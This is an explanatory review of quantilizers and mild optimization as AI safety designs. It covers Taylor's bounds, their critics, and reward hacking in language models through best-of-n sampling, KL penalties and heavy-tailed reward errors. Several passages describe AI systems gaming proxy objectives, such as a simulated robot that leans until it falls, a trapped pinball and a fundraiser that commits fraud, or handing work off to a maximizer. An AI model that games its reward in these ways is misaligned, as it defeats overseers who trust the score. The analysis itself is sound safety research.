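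The count's relevance to real machines is disputed. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, criticizes an earlier theorem by Turner and colleagues, which the 2022 paper generalizes. In his example, he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping those values would make him prefer to rob her, and adding blackmail and murder to the list of options would greatly increase the number of rearrangements that favor crime. But the existence of these rearrangements doesn't make him more likely to commit a crime. Similarly, an AI's designers don't draw its goals at random from a list of rearrangements.

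Thorstad also imagines replacing the single "shut down" state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep and from which it can never return. With enough such states, the theorem implies that most rearrangements favor going to Dreamland. Either this is an easy way to make AIs safe, or a sensible agent would see that the states are much the same, in which case counting states was never a good guide to its behavior. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) is more sympathetic. He finds some truth in the idea that power is useful for most goals, but shows that one often can't rank an agent's options by power without knowing its goals. He argues that the idea predicts more when an agent has a good chance of getting nearly absolute power.

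These objections apply equally to maximizers and satisficers. If counting rearrangements is a good reason to worry about an AI that maximizes, it is also a reason to worry about one that accepts anything above 3, and if it is a poor reason, it doesn't show that the satisficer is safer.

For quantilizers, Turner and Tadepalli prove the theorem only when the base distribution gives every option the same probability. The top fifth of the five fundraising plans would then be plan E alone. A base distribution taken from human behavior gives E a probability of 1 in 10,000, and the agent's choice no longer depends on expected utility alone.

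Choosing at random can be very safe or very dangerous, depending on what the agent is choosing. In a footnote, Turner and Tadepalli contrast turning a steering wheel at random with driving to a randomly chosen destination. Their random agent does the second, which takes skill. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) give conditions under which a sufficiently capable agent that maximizes a fixed objective based on outcomes will tend to cause a catastrophe, unless its designers supply an impractically large amount of information about what they want. Under the same conditions, random behavior is safe. A coding agent that typed at random could hardly damage a power grid, because even writing a change that the grid's operators accepted would take considerable competence.

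Marklund and colleagues conclude that avoiding catastrophe with such an objective requires limiting the agent's capabilities, and that the right limit also produces valuable results. Their theorem is about maximizers, but it helps explain why a satisficer that picks blindly among good-enough outcomes isn't mild. It can still use all its abilities to bring about the outcome it picks.

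## How does a quantilizer limit the search, and what does that guarantee?

A quantilizer also picks at random among good options, but it favors the ones people would ordinarily choose. Taylor's design takes a proxy objective, a base distribution, and a number q that sets how far the AI may depart from ordinary behavior to get a higher score. She proved that q also limits the expected harm from anything the proxy objective leaves out, even if the designers don't know what that is.

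### From the base distribution to a choice

The quantilizer ranks its possible actions by expected score. Starting from the top, it adds up their base probabilities until the total reaches q. It then draws one of the actions it has counted, giving each a chance equal to its base probability divided by q, so that the chances add up to 1.

Suppose the fundraising AI has q = 0.2. Plan E, the fraudulent appeal, contributes 0.0001 to the total. Plan D, pressing reluctant donors, brings the total to 0.05, and plan C, the matched-gift campaign, brings it to exactly 0.2. The AI divides each plan's contribution by 0.2, so it chooses C with probability 0.75, D with probability 0.2495 and E with probability 0.0005, and never chooses A or B.

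With q = 0.1, the total reaches q partway through plan C. D and E use up 0.05, which leaves 0.05 for C, a third of its base probability. The AI then chooses C with probability 0.5, D with probability 0.499 and E with probability 0.001. Turner and Tadepalli state the same rule using a cutoff score, which is the lowest score for which the actions scoring above it have a total base probability of at most q. Here the cutoff is 40. The rule divides the base probability of each action above the cutoff by q, and actions exactly at the cutoff share the remaining probability.

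A quantilizer with q = 1 imitates the base distribution. As q approaches 0, it becomes a maximizer that considers only actions with nonzero probability under the base distribution.

### Why the hidden cost stays limited

Write D(a) for the base probability of an action and Q(a) for the probability that the quantilizer takes it. An action inside the top fraction gets D(a)/q, the action on the boundary gets that or less, and all other actions get nothing. So for every action,

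Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q.

No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base distribution. Now let c(a) be the action's hidden cost, which may be zero but not negative. The quantilizer's expected hidden cost is the sum of Q(a) × c(a) over all actions. Replacing each Q(a) with D(a)/q can only make this sum larger, so

expected hidden cost of quantilizing ≤ (1/q) × expected hidden cost of imitation.

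In MIRI's examples, a 0.1-quantilizer costs at most ten times as much as imitation, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most a hundred times as much.

The proof works for any non-negative cost, so the designers don't have to identify the harmful actions. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems facing agents that are part of the world they reason about, compares this to taking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. The chosen apple is probably good, even if nobody has inspected the heap.

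Designers can also use the bound to choose q. If ordinary behavior has an expected hidden cost of 1.5 and they will accept 10, they can set q to 1.5/10 = 0.15. But they need a reliable estimate of the ordinary cost, which is hard to get when most of that cost comes from a rare action. In the fundraising example, a record of 1,000 ordinary campaigns has about a 90 percent chance of containing no fraud. Designers who relied on such a record would estimate the expected cost at 0.5 and set q to 0.05, and the AI's real expected cost would be 30, three times their limit.

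### The fundraising AI at different settings

The table applies the rule to the five plans. The figures are rounded.

| q | Chance of fraud | Expected money | Expected hidden cost | Expected net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 0.0001 | 20.0 | 1.5 | 18.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.0005 | 45.0 | 7.5 | 37.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 50.0 | 15.0 | 35.1 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 60.4 | 109.9 | −49.5 |
| 0.0001 (maximizer) | 1 | 100.0 | 10,000.0 | −9,900.0 |

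At q = 0.2 the AI is twice as useful as the typical fundraiser, even after subtracting the hidden costs. Those costs are five times as high as under imitation, and at q = 0.1 they are ten times as high. Both increases are the largest the bound allows, because the top fraction includes both harmful plans. At q = 0.01 the bound is about 150, but the cost is only 110, because the AI can no longer choose D as often as the bound would permit.

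The best setting in this example is 0.2, and settings below about 0.02 do more harm than good. The designers would have trouble discovering this by experiment, because the AI's objective counts only money, and the money column keeps improving as the setting gets lower. *Embedded Agency* criticizes quantilization for this reason. Lowering the setting seems to improve performance until the system fails, possibly without warning.

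### Why no other strategy has a better guarantee

Taylor also proved that no strategy that respects the same limit gets a higher expected score. Each action has a maximum probability of D(a)/q, and the probabilities must sum to 1. A quantilizer gets the highest expected score possible because it gives the highest-scoring action its maximum probability, then the next highest, and so on until the total reaches 1.

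A strategy that ignores these maximums can't keep hidden costs within the bound in every case. Suppose the AI always chose plan C, making it about 6.7 times as likely as under the base distribution. If C had a hidden cost of 10 and the other plans had none, the average hidden cost would be 1.5 under imitation and 10 under this strategy. That increase is also about 6.7 times, more than the fivefold increase that q = 0.2 permits. C is actually harmless, and always choosing it would yield a net value of 40, compared with the quantilizer's 37.5, but the designers would have to know that C was harmless.

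Arbital describes quantilizing as the best play against an opponent who can make some outcomes arbitrarily bad, as long as ordinary behavior doesn't become too harmful on average. The opponent can easily ruin an outcome that ordinary behavior hardly ever produces, since this barely affects the average. The quantilizer therefore spreads its choices over a range of good outcomes instead of aiming at one.

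Cutting off the top of the ranking as well can be the better strategy if the proxy objective becomes unreliable faster toward the top than Taylor assumes. If the AI could not choose E, for example, a 0.2-quantilizer's net value would rise from 37.5 to about 42.5. But Taylor assumes only that hidden costs are low on average across ordinary behavior. The harm could just as well be in C, and then removing E would lose money without making the AI safer.

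A more common way to combine optimization with imitation is to give the AI a single score that rewards both high performance and similarity to human behavior. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, points out that an agent maximizing such a score may still always choose the same action. If people choose among 100,000 equally likely versions of a letter and the AI always sends the same one, it makes that version 100,000 times as likely. With a continuous range of actions, each action has a base probability of zero, and there is no limit on how much harm the chosen one might do.

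### Quantilizing as a random search

A quantilizer can get its choice probabilities from Simon's stopping rule. Suppose the fundraising AI draws plans from the base distribution, one at a time, and carries out the first that raises at least 40. It has a 0.15 chance of stopping at plan C on the first draw, a 0.8 × 0.15 = 0.12 chance of rejecting the first plan and stopping at C on the second, a 0.096 chance of stopping at C on the third, and so on. These chances add up to 0.15/0.2 = 0.75, which is the 0.2-quantilizer's chance of choosing C. The same calculation gives 0.2495 for D and 0.0005 for E.

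The two procedures match because a fifth of all draws reach 40. The AI looks at five plans on average. If offers are evenly spread between 0 and 1, the house-seller with a level of 0.8 also sees five offers on average, and he is a 0.2-quantilizer too. To match a 0.1-quantilizer with a level of 40, the AI would have to reject plan C two out of every three times it came up and keep drawing.

So MIRI's claim that quantilization formalizes satisficing is right about one kind of satisficing, in which the AI considers options at random and stops at the first one that is good enough. A threshold of 40 alone still permits plan E, but the AI is unlikely to choose E because it will usually find another good enough plan first.

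This protection disappears if the AI steers its search toward high scores. Suppose it has learned to look for lucrative ideas, so E comes up about a hundred times as often relative to the other plans. It still accepts the first plan that raises 40, but it now chooses E almost 5 percent of the time instead of 0.05 percent, and its expected net value falls from 37.5 to about −431. If it examined the plans from the highest score down, it would choose E every time.

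Blind search is slow when q is small, so designers may find it hard to avoid steering. An AI with q set to one in a million would have to evaluate a million plans on average before it found one to carry out. It could find good plans faster by improving a promising draft step by step, but it would then have to correct for the bias this introduced so that each plan's final probability stayed the same. Taylor's definition specifies those probabilities but doesn't provide a fast way to achieve them. Language-model developers often use a related method, drawing a fixed number of answers and keeping the best.

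### Many decisions and many copies

The bound applies to a single decision. If an AI quantilizes each of n decisions separately, a particular sequence of actions can become up to (1/q)^n times as likely as under the base distribution. With q = 0.1, a sequence of six actions can become up to a million times as likely.

This matters when the harm comes from a combination of actions. Suppose the AI runs six campaigns aimed at the same donors, and pressing them once is unpleasant but pressing them all six times ruins them. A typical fundraiser chooses plan D with probability 0.0499 in each campaign, so the chance of pressing the donors in all six is about 1 in 65 million. The 0.1-quantilizer chooses D with probability 0.499 in each campaign, which raises that chance to about 1 in 65.

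If each action instead causes its own harm and the harms add up, the old bound still holds. Six campaigns by the AI have at most ten times the expected hidden harm of six campaigns by a person. Taylor warned against relying on this. She imagined an AI that buys or sells one share every minute, while another computer records its trades as ones and zeros and, after a million minutes, runs the result as a program. Each trade is ordinary, but a million of them could encode a dangerous program. An AI that quantilized each trade separately would have no reason to write such a program, but checking that each trade was ordinary could not rule it out.

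Deploying many copies of an AI has the same effect as giving one AI many decisions. If six charities in a town each use a 0.1-quantilizer, the chance that all six copies press the same donors in the same week can again be a million times what it would be with six human fundraisers acting independently. If the copies also use the same random numbers, they always make the same choice, so all six press the donors with probability 0.499. That is about 32 million times the human figure, although each copy stays within the bound.

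Rare harms also become likely. Among 1,000 ordinary fundraisers running one campaign each, the chance that at least one commits fraud is about 10 percent. Among 1,000 copies of the 0.1-quantilizer, it is about 63 percent. The expected number of frauds rises tenfold, from 0.1 to 1, which is within the bound, but that increase matters a great deal if a single fraud could do irreversible damage.

The remedy is to quantilize once, over whole policies. A policy is a complete plan for what to do in every situation, and it can cover every copy of the AI. In Taylor's example, an agent names two numbers between 0 and 1 and scores their sum. All numbers are equally likely under the base distribution, and q = 1/8. An agent that quantilizes each choice separately always names two numbers above 0.875. The base distribution produces such a pair once in 64 times, so if all the harm comes from such pairs,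 quantilizing each choice separately makes harm 64 times as likely. An agent that quantilizes over pairs draws from all pairs that add up to at least 1.5. It names two numbers above 0.875 one time in eight, so harm is only eight times as likely as under the base distribution.

The safer agent also scores lower, averaging 1.67 compared with 1.875. The loss grows with the number of decisions. Spreading q = 0.1 evenly over six decisions gives each a q of about 0.68, and spreading it over 1,000 copies gives each about 0.998, which is hardly different from imitation. A large deployment therefore usually can't have both a strong guarantee and a large improvement over human performance.

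An intermediate option is available if the designers can assume that hidden harms belong to particular situations and add up over time. They can then directly calculate the best policy under that assumption. Linear programming, a standard mathematical method, does this in a reasonable time when the number of situations is limited and the rules are known. But this approach relies on the same sort of assumption that fails in the stock-trading example.

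Drawing at random from the best policies can also fail if many of them rely on the same error. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), Everitt and colleagues consider an agent whose reward signal is wrong in one situation, where it gives a high reward for something worthless. If many routes lead to that situation, many policies score highly by going there, and a random draw from the top policies will mostly pick one of these. A base distribution taken from human behavior would help only if people rarely took any of those routes.

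### Is a quantilizer just an optimizer with a short output?

One critic argues that quantilizing adds nothing to the older idea of letting an AI optimize fully but restricting how much it can output. A bit is a yes-or-no choice, so n bits can distinguish 2^n strategies. The critic claims that a q-quantilizer achieves about as much as a perfect optimizer that has to describe its strategy in log2(1/q) bits, give or take a constant number of bits. This is about 3.3 bits when q is 0.1 and about 20 when q is one in a million.

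The first half of the argument shows that the restricted optimizer can match the quantilizer. It uses a numbered list of strategies drawn at random from the base distribution. If q is one in a million, the first strategy in the top millionth will probably appear around the millionth place. The optimizer can specify that strategy by its number, which takes about 20 bits, plus a few more to describe how to generate the list.

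For the other half, suppose the best strategy that fits into 20 bits is a short computer program. If the base distribution favors short programs, as random code would, this program makes up roughly a millionth of the distribution. A quantilizer with q slightly smaller than that must do at least as well as the program. The critic concludes that quantilizers fail, since MIRI researchers had already rejected restricting outputs as a way to control a powerful AI.

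This is a good argument against treating a small q as harmless. Twenty bits are enough to single out one strategy in a million, and if such a strategy starts a powerful optimizer, a quantilizer whose base distribution is random programs may well find it. But the equivalence only concerns how highly the two agents score, and one may get its score more safely than the other.

Three bits are enough to give each of the five fundraising plans its own label. An optimizer limited to three bits of output could therefore still choose the fraudulent appeal, and would do so every time, whereas a quantilizer with q = 1/8 would choose it with probability 0.0008. The optimizer would be safer if plans people commonly choose had short labels and plans they rarely choose had long ones. Fraud would then need a label of about 13 bits, which is too long for the optimizer to output. The safety of both methods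 comes from knowing what people ordinarily do, which a limit on output length doesn't provide by itself.

### Would a quantilizer stay a quantilizer?

A satisficer may turn itself into a maximizer, because a maximizer would also meet the satisficer's threshold. A quantilizer treats rewriting itself, or handing the job to a maximizer, as an action like any other, with a base probability. If a typical fundraiser would do this once in a million times, a 0.1-quantilizer does it at most once in 100,000 times, however well the action scores. MIRI gives this as a reason to expect that quantilizers will avoid delegating to maximizers. In Arbital's entry on mild optimization, Yudkowsky considers this tendency the most important idea in the design.

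*Embedded Agency* expresses more doubt, because a quantilizer has no special reason to keep its own rule when it improves itself or builds other agents. This is compatible with what MIRI and Yudkowsky point out. The bound makes a quantilizer unlikely to choose a maximizer as its successor, but only because that choice is unusual. An unusual successor that quantilizes is no more likely. A quantilizer with even a small chance of building a maximizer isn't reflectively stable, because its rule allows successors that don't quantilize.

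The small chance that the AI becomes a maximizer also accumulates. If it is 1 in 100,000 at each decision, the AI has a 63 percent chance of having become one after 100,000 decisions, and a maximizer has no reason to change back. The chance at each decision may also be larger than that. If companies routinely hand work to optimizing software, an AI that imitates their employees will often hand work to it too.

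### When ordinary behavior has hidden benefits

The bound assumes that whatever the proxy objective leaves out is harmful, but ordinary behavior may also do good that nobody thought to count. Standard fundraising letters might keep lonely donors in touch with the charity, and an AI that replaced the letters with something more lucrative would end that contact. MIRI mentions that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to have either very high or very low value.

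Carey examined what each strategy can guarantee when hidden effects may be good or bad. Like Taylor, he assumed that the average hidden effect of ordinary behavior is at worst a small loss, k, which is 1.5 in the fundraising example. The best strategy then depends on how large the hidden effects of a single action can be.

If no action has a hidden benefit of more than b, quantilizing with a suitable q still gives the best guarantee, but the guaranteed value is now the expected score minus k/q minus b(1 − q)/q. The last term is needed because unnoticed benefits in ordinary plans can offset harms in other plans, so a small average loss may conceal larger harms than before. With b = 0, a 0.2-quantilizer guarantees an expected net value of 45 − 7.5 = 37.5. With b = 5, it guarantees only 17.5, less than the 18.5 from imitation, while a milder quantilizer with q = 0.5 guarantees about 22.

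Now suppose that hidden benefits can be of any size, but the hidden harm from any action is capped. The best guarantee then comes from either maximizing or imitating. If the cap were 10, the AI could choose the plan that raises 100 and be sure of a net value of at least 90. Imitation would guarantee 18.5. Carey proves that no other strategy can guarantee more than a weighted average of these two figures, which can't exceed the higher one.

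If benefits and harms are both unlimited, only imitating the base distribution guarantees anything. Suppose that plan A, the standard letters, has a hidden benefit of 1,000, and plan C has a hidden harm of 3,333. The typical fundraiser uses A half the time and C 15 percent of the time, so the two effects cancel out almost exactly. A 0.2-quantilizer never uses A and uses C three quarters of the time, for an average loss of about 2,500. Larger hidden effects could make the loss arbitrarily large, and any strategy that differs from the base distribution is vulnerable to some version of this problem.

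Taylor's original assumption is plausible for a narrow task in which people do little good by accident. It is less plausible for an AI with wide responsibilities, whose actions could do both great good and great harm over a long period, so the guarantee would fail in the cases where people most want to rely on it.

### Early experiments

Everitt and colleagues compared quantilizing with ordinary reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward. Their agent moved around a five-by-five grid. One square displayed a reward of 1 but was worth 0. One, two or four other squares correctly displayed a reward of 0.9, and the empty squares were worth 0.1. The quantilizing agent visited every square, picked one at random from those whose displayed reward exceeded a threshold, and stayed there. Its base distribution gave every square the same probability.

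After a million steps, Q-learning, a standard learning algorithm, was spending nearly all its time on the worthless square, and its average true reward was about 0.01 in the grid with four good squares. The quantilizing agents got between 0.67 and 0.77, close to the 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 expected from an agent that picks at random from four good squares and one bad one. With only one good square, the same calculation gives 0.45, but the agents got between 0.05 and 0.38, and the strictest threshold did worst.

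These are averages over 100 runs. Individual runs varied widely because an agent that happened to pick the worthless square stayed on it. The experiment confirms that random choice helps when good options outnumber bad ones, but it doesn't test whether human behavior makes a good base distribution.

Carey tested quantilizers based on human behavior in three standard simulated tasks, changing the rewards so that the proxy objective was misleading. He collected new human demonstrations for Mountain Car and Hopper, and took those for Video Pinball from an existing dataset. The quantilizers were neural networks trained to imitate only the demonstrations that scored best on the proxy. He compared them with networks that imitated all the demonstrations and with reinforcement learners that maximized the proxy.

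In Mountain Car, the real task is to drive out of a valley and reach a finish line quickly, but the proxy rewarded the car for being far to the right at each moment. The maximizer stayed on the right-hand hill without crossing the line. In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot has to move forward without falling. The proxy measured how far the robot leaned forward, and the maximizer leaned until it fell over. In Video Pinball, the proxy was the game's own score, and the maximizer trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it could bounce indefinitely. Carey considered this undesirable and subtracted a penalty for it from the true score.

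The quantilizers got a higher true score than the maximizers in all three tasks, but they were much better than plain imitation only in Hopper with q = 0.01. Quantilizers with a larger q barely improved on the imitator in Hopper. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers were somewhat worse than the imitator. Carey claims in his abstract that quantilization outperforms the baselines on these tasks, but only the maximizing baseline was outperformed in all three.

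The theory doesn't explain this pattern. The bound applied only to Video Pinball, because the hidden effect there could only be a penalty, yet quantilizing helped most in Hopper. Carey notes that practice might differ from theory because the quantilizers had only a sample of human behavior to learn from and the networks imitated it imperfectly. The sample size may have mattered a good deal, since the best 1 percent of demonstrations was about 38 of 3,835 in Hopper but only about four of 380 in Video Pinball. In Hopper, the people who leaned further forward also tended to perform better, so choosing demonstrations by the proxy meant imitating better players.

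## How well does limiting optimization work in language models?

Developers of language models routinely limit optimization pressure, because optimizing too hard for a high score starts to make answers worse. The score usually comes from a reward model, a second neural network that learns from people's choices between pairs of answers to predict which ones they will like. The score is a proxy objective, and nobody knows where all its errors are. Developers may draw several answers and keep the highest-scoring one, or they may train the model on the score with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. In both cases, the starting model supplies the base distribution, whether or not it represents a typical person well.

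### Keeping the best of n answers

Best-of-n sampling draws n answers to the same request, scores them with a reward model and returns the one with the highest score. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, notes that the method needs no extra training and works with almost any model, but that a larger n makes it easier to find answers that exploit the reward model's errors.

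Best-of-n sampling can select an answer only if it appears among the n draws, which happens with at most n times the answer's base probability. Best-of-n therefore has the same cap as a quantilizer with q = 1/n, and its expected hidden harm is at most n times that of ordinary behavior.

A quantilizer uses this allowance to make every answer above its cutoff more likely by the same factor, while best-of-n increases the likelihood of the highest-ranked answers most. By the reward model's ranking, the best of ten answers beats 91 percent of ordinary answers on average, and a 0.1-quantilizer's answer beats 95 percent. A quantilizer with q of about 0.18 would also average 91 percent, but it would make no answer more than about 5.5 times as likely as before, whereas best-of-ten makes some answers almost ten times as likely.

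If the fundraising AI draws n plans and carries out the one that raises the most money, the results are as follows.

| n | Chance of fraud | Expected money | Expected hidden cost | Expected net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 0.0001 | 20.0 | 1.5 | 18.5 |
| 5 | 0.0005 | 37.7 | 7.3 | 30.4 |
| 9 | 0.0009 | 44.7 | 12.7 | 32.0 |
| 20 | 0.0020 | 52.7 | 26.4 | 26.3 |
| 100 | 0.0100 | 60.3 | 109.3 | −49.1 |

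The money keeps rising, but the net value peaks at nine draws and then falls. Even the peak is below the 37.5 that a 0.2-quantilizer achieves.

### Charging for departures from the starting model

The usual charge is a multiple of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. For each outcome, take the logarithm of its new probability divided by its old one, multiply by the new probability, and add up the results:

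KL = sum of P(x) × ln(P(x)/D(x)),

where D is the old distribution and P the new one. Suppose the starting model writes an honest letter 90 percent of the time and an exaggerated one 10 percent of the time, and training makes the two equally likely. The divergence is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1) = −0.29 + 0.80, or about 0.51. It would be zero if nothing had changed.

Suppose the two outcomes are fraud and everything else, and training raises the chance of fraud from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100. The divergence is 0.01 × ln(100) + 0.99 × ln(0.99/0.9999), or about 0.036. Fraud has become a hundred times as likely, yet the divergence is only a fourteenth of what it was for the letters. This is because KL divergence is an average weighted by each outcome's probability after training, so fraud gets a weight of only 0.01.

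A limit on KL divergence is a weaker guarantee than a quantilizer's cap. The 0.2-quantilizer in the fundraising example has a divergence of ln(5), or about 1.61, and commits fraud once in 2,000 campaigns. An AI that behaves like a typical fundraiser 77 percent of the time and commits fraud the other 23 percent has the same divergence.

An AI trained with a KL penalty maximizes its expected score minus β times its divergence from the starting model, so a larger β penalizes departures more heavily. The best solution multiplies each answer's old probability by e^(score/β), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) point out in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that an answer's probability can therefore grow exponentially relative to its old value as β gets smaller.

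With β = 20, the fundraising AI's divergence is only 0.41, about a quarter of the quantilizer's. But it commits fraud almost eight times as often as the quantilizer, raises less money (34.7 compared with 45), and has a net value of about −7. The best β is around 75, where the net value is 19.2, hardly better than imitation. The KL penalty does badly in this example because the fraudulent appeal has by far the highest score. If the worst plan raised only slightly more than the others, the AI would not favor it much.

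### Heavy-tailed and light-tailed errors

How well a KL penalty works depends on how quickly errors become rare as they get larger. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential curve as x grows. Formally, e^(tx) times that chance grows without limit for every positive t. Stock-market returns are heavy-tailed, while a bell curve is light-tailed.

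In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) treat the reward model's score as true quality plus an error. They prove that if the score is heavy-tailed, a model can achieve an arbitrarily high average score while its KL divergence from the starting model is arbitrarily close to zero. If the heavy tail comes from the error and true quality is light-tailed, the resulting behavior may be no better than the starting model's.

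The proof makes answers with enormous scores slightly more common. An answer that scores 1,000 adds 10 to the average if it appears once in 100 answers, and one that scores a million adds the same amount if it appears once in 100,000. The table shows the penalty for these changes if the chance of exceeding a score x was originally 1/x³ (heavy-tailed) or e^(−x) (light-tailed).

| Scores made more common | New chance | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail |
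|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| Above 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

In both rows, the average score rises by at least 10. As the scores get more extreme, the penalty falls toward zero under the heavy tail but stays near 10 under the light tail, where answers with such scores were very improbable to begin with.

Kwa and colleagues don't claim that training will find these solutions, since that depends on how training proceeds. A bounded reward would rule them out but can introduce a new error. For example, a stock-trading agent with capped rewards may receive the same penalty for a large loss as for a ruinous one.

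Heavy-tailed errors are also bad for quantilizers. Kwa and colleagues consider an agent that draws at random from the answers scoring above a threshold, which they describe as a possible model of a satisficer. This is quantilizing if the draw follows the base distribution. They prove that when errors are independent of quality and have a sufficiently heavy tail, the expected quality of the chosen answer approaches the average for the base distribution as the threshold rises.

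Suppose that answers' quality is spread evenly from 0 to 10 and that a scoring error adds 100 points to one answer in a thousand. A quantilizer with q = 0.03 mostly chooses excellent answers, with an average quality of about 9.7. At q = 0.001, it chooses only answers with the error, and their average quality is 5, the same as that of an answer picked at random. The average could be lower if the error tended to occur in bad answers.

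Relaxing the KL penalty makes expected quality rise without limit if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and if there is no upper limit to how good an answer can be.

Kwa and colleagues tested which case applies to two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 sequences of random text with each model, and used the larger one to score 16,000 sequences that a chat model had written. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, although the larger model's scores for random text were ambiguous. They then searched for sequences that the larger model would rate unusually highly. Using the highest-scoring sequence 1 percent of the time would produce a KL divergence of about 13 and raise the average score by only about 0.02.

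This suggests that the catastrophic case doesn't describe these two models, but doesn't prove it, because no search can cover the more than 10^2000 possible sequences. Errors probably also depend on quality, whereas the reassuring theorem assumes they don't. In one of Kwa and colleagues' counterexamples, errors average zero at every level of quality but occur only in mediocre answers. The highest scores then go to mediocre answers with lucky errors, even without heavy tails.

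### When more draws make the answers worse

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the effect of optimizing too strongly for a reward model's score. They used one reward model as the measure of true quality, trained other models to imitate its preferences, and optimized for the imitations' scores. True quality rose at first, then fell while the imitations' scores were still rising. Kwa and colleagues suspect that errors related to quality explain the fall, since the reward models they tested were light-tailed.

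Huang and colleagues worked out when the decline sets in for best-of-n. They compare it with an ideal way of answering and show that the shortfall in quality is at most roughly

C/n + ε√n,

leaving out constants and logarithms. C measures how rarely the starting model gives answers like the ideal ones, and ε is the reward model's typical error on ordinary answers. If C is 10 and ε is 0.01, the sum is about 1.03 with ten draws, 0.20 with 100 and 0.33 with 1,000.

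The first term shrinks because more draws are more likely to include a good answer. The second grows because best-of-n can make an answer up to n times as likely. The average squared error among the chosen answers can then be up to n times as large, which makes the typical error up to √n times as large. This is Taylor's bound applied to a reward model's errors. Huang and colleagues construct cases in which the shortfall does grow this way, and they note that developers may be unable to tell where the decline starts for a particular request.

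InferenceTimePessimism never picks an answer that scores below a cutoff. Above the cutoff, it raises an answer's probability in proportion to how far the score exceeds the cutoff. This is a compromise between a quantilizer, which raises the probability of every answer above the cutoff equally, and a KL penalty, which raises probability exponentially with score. The number of draws and the strength of the preference for high scores are separate settings, so drawing more answers doesn't push quality below the guaranteed level.

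Huang and colleagues compared the two methods on mathematics and science questions, choosing from up to 8,192 answers. The table shows how much each method changed the accuracy of a small model, Phi-3-Mini, on grade-school mathematics problems. It lists the reward models from smallest to largest.

| Reward model | Best-of-n | InferenceTimePessimism |
|---|---|---|
| OASST | −5.6% | +0.9% |
| Gemma-RM | +4.1% | +5.6% |
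| Llama-RM | +12.1% | +12.0% |
| Armo-RM | +13.1% | +12.4% |

With the smallest reward model, best-of-n did worse than taking a single answer, and Huang and colleagues' alternative prevented the loss. With the two largest, the two methods did about equally well. Across all the tasks, many of the differences were not statistically significant, even though the researchers had picked the best setting for their own method. Improving the reward model helped much more than changing how the AI used it. The researchers think right-or-wrong questions may be particularly easy for best-of-n, and that judging a whole proof could give a different result.

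Another approach is to increase optimization only until answer quality peaks. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare best-of-n to an auction in which the winner is usually the bidder who most overestimated the prize. They use a softer version that draws n answers and picks one at random, with higher-scoring answers more likely to be picked. Their algorithm, HedgeTune, adjusts how strongly the choice favors high scores, looking for the setting at which higher-scoring answers no longer tend to be better among those the AI would choose.

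They argue that quality has at most one turning point as optimization pressure increases, which would make the peak easy to find. They state this for any bounded measure of quality, but it requires a fairly simple relation between quality and score. For example, suppose answers ranked between the 50th and 99th percentiles by score are worth 1, those in the top 0.01 percent are also worth 1, and all others are worth 0. Best-of-n then has an expected quality of about 0.92 with seven draws, 0.10 with 1,000 and almost 1 with 100,000. An algorithm that looks for a turning point could stop at the wrong one.

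In a controlled test, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 answers to one request and reversed the relation between score and quality for the highest-scoring ones. When the reversal affected the top 5 percent, hedging gave about 10 percent higher quality than best-of-n from around 50 draws onward. A more realistic test followed Gao's design and used small reward models trained on another model's preferences, some of them with a quarter of the labels wrong. Hedging again avoided the decline in quality. If a reward model was misleading from the start, the best setting was to ignore it and use the starting model unchanged.

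HedgeTune needs a sample of answers with known true quality. Developers can sometimes get one from a better reward model that is too expensive to use all the time. Such a sample would let the fundraising designers see the net value fall as the pressure rose, but only if it was large enough to include a fraud.

Softening the choice has also had mixed results in robotics. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tests it on models that control robots from images and instructions, with 75 candidate actions at a time. Without selection, the robots completed 43.8 percent of tasks safely. Some settings raised that rate by about 8 or 9 percentage points, but a very soft choice lost most of the gain. No setting was best for both safe completion and avoiding violations under every type of error. Combining several reward models also reduces the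 exploitation of errors but doesn't eliminate it, according to research reviewed in *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026).

### Counting wins instead of value

Best-of-n looks better when judged by how often its answers beat the starting model's. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, measure this win rate, counting ties as half. They argue that it fits practice better than average quality does, because developers usually train and test reward models by comparing pairs of answers, and no one observes a true numerical score.

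By this measure, best-of-n with a well-chosen n does nearly as well as any method that samples and scores answers can. Drawing too many answers still makes the results worse, because part of the shortfall grows with n times the reward model's error, which is how often it ranks two ordinary answers in the wrong order.

The verdict is more favorable because a win rate does not measure the size of a loss. In the fundraising example, the best of 100 plans has a higher net value than a typical fundraiser's plan about 96 percent of the time, while a 0.2-quantilizer's plan does so about 90 percent of the time. Yet the expected net value is −49 for the best of 100 and 37.5 for the quantilizer. Fraud lowers net value by 10,000 but counts as only one lost comparison in the win rate. Win rates are reasonable for judging chatbot answers that differ slightly in quality, but they are a poor measure of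 safety when a few mistakes could cause most of the harm.

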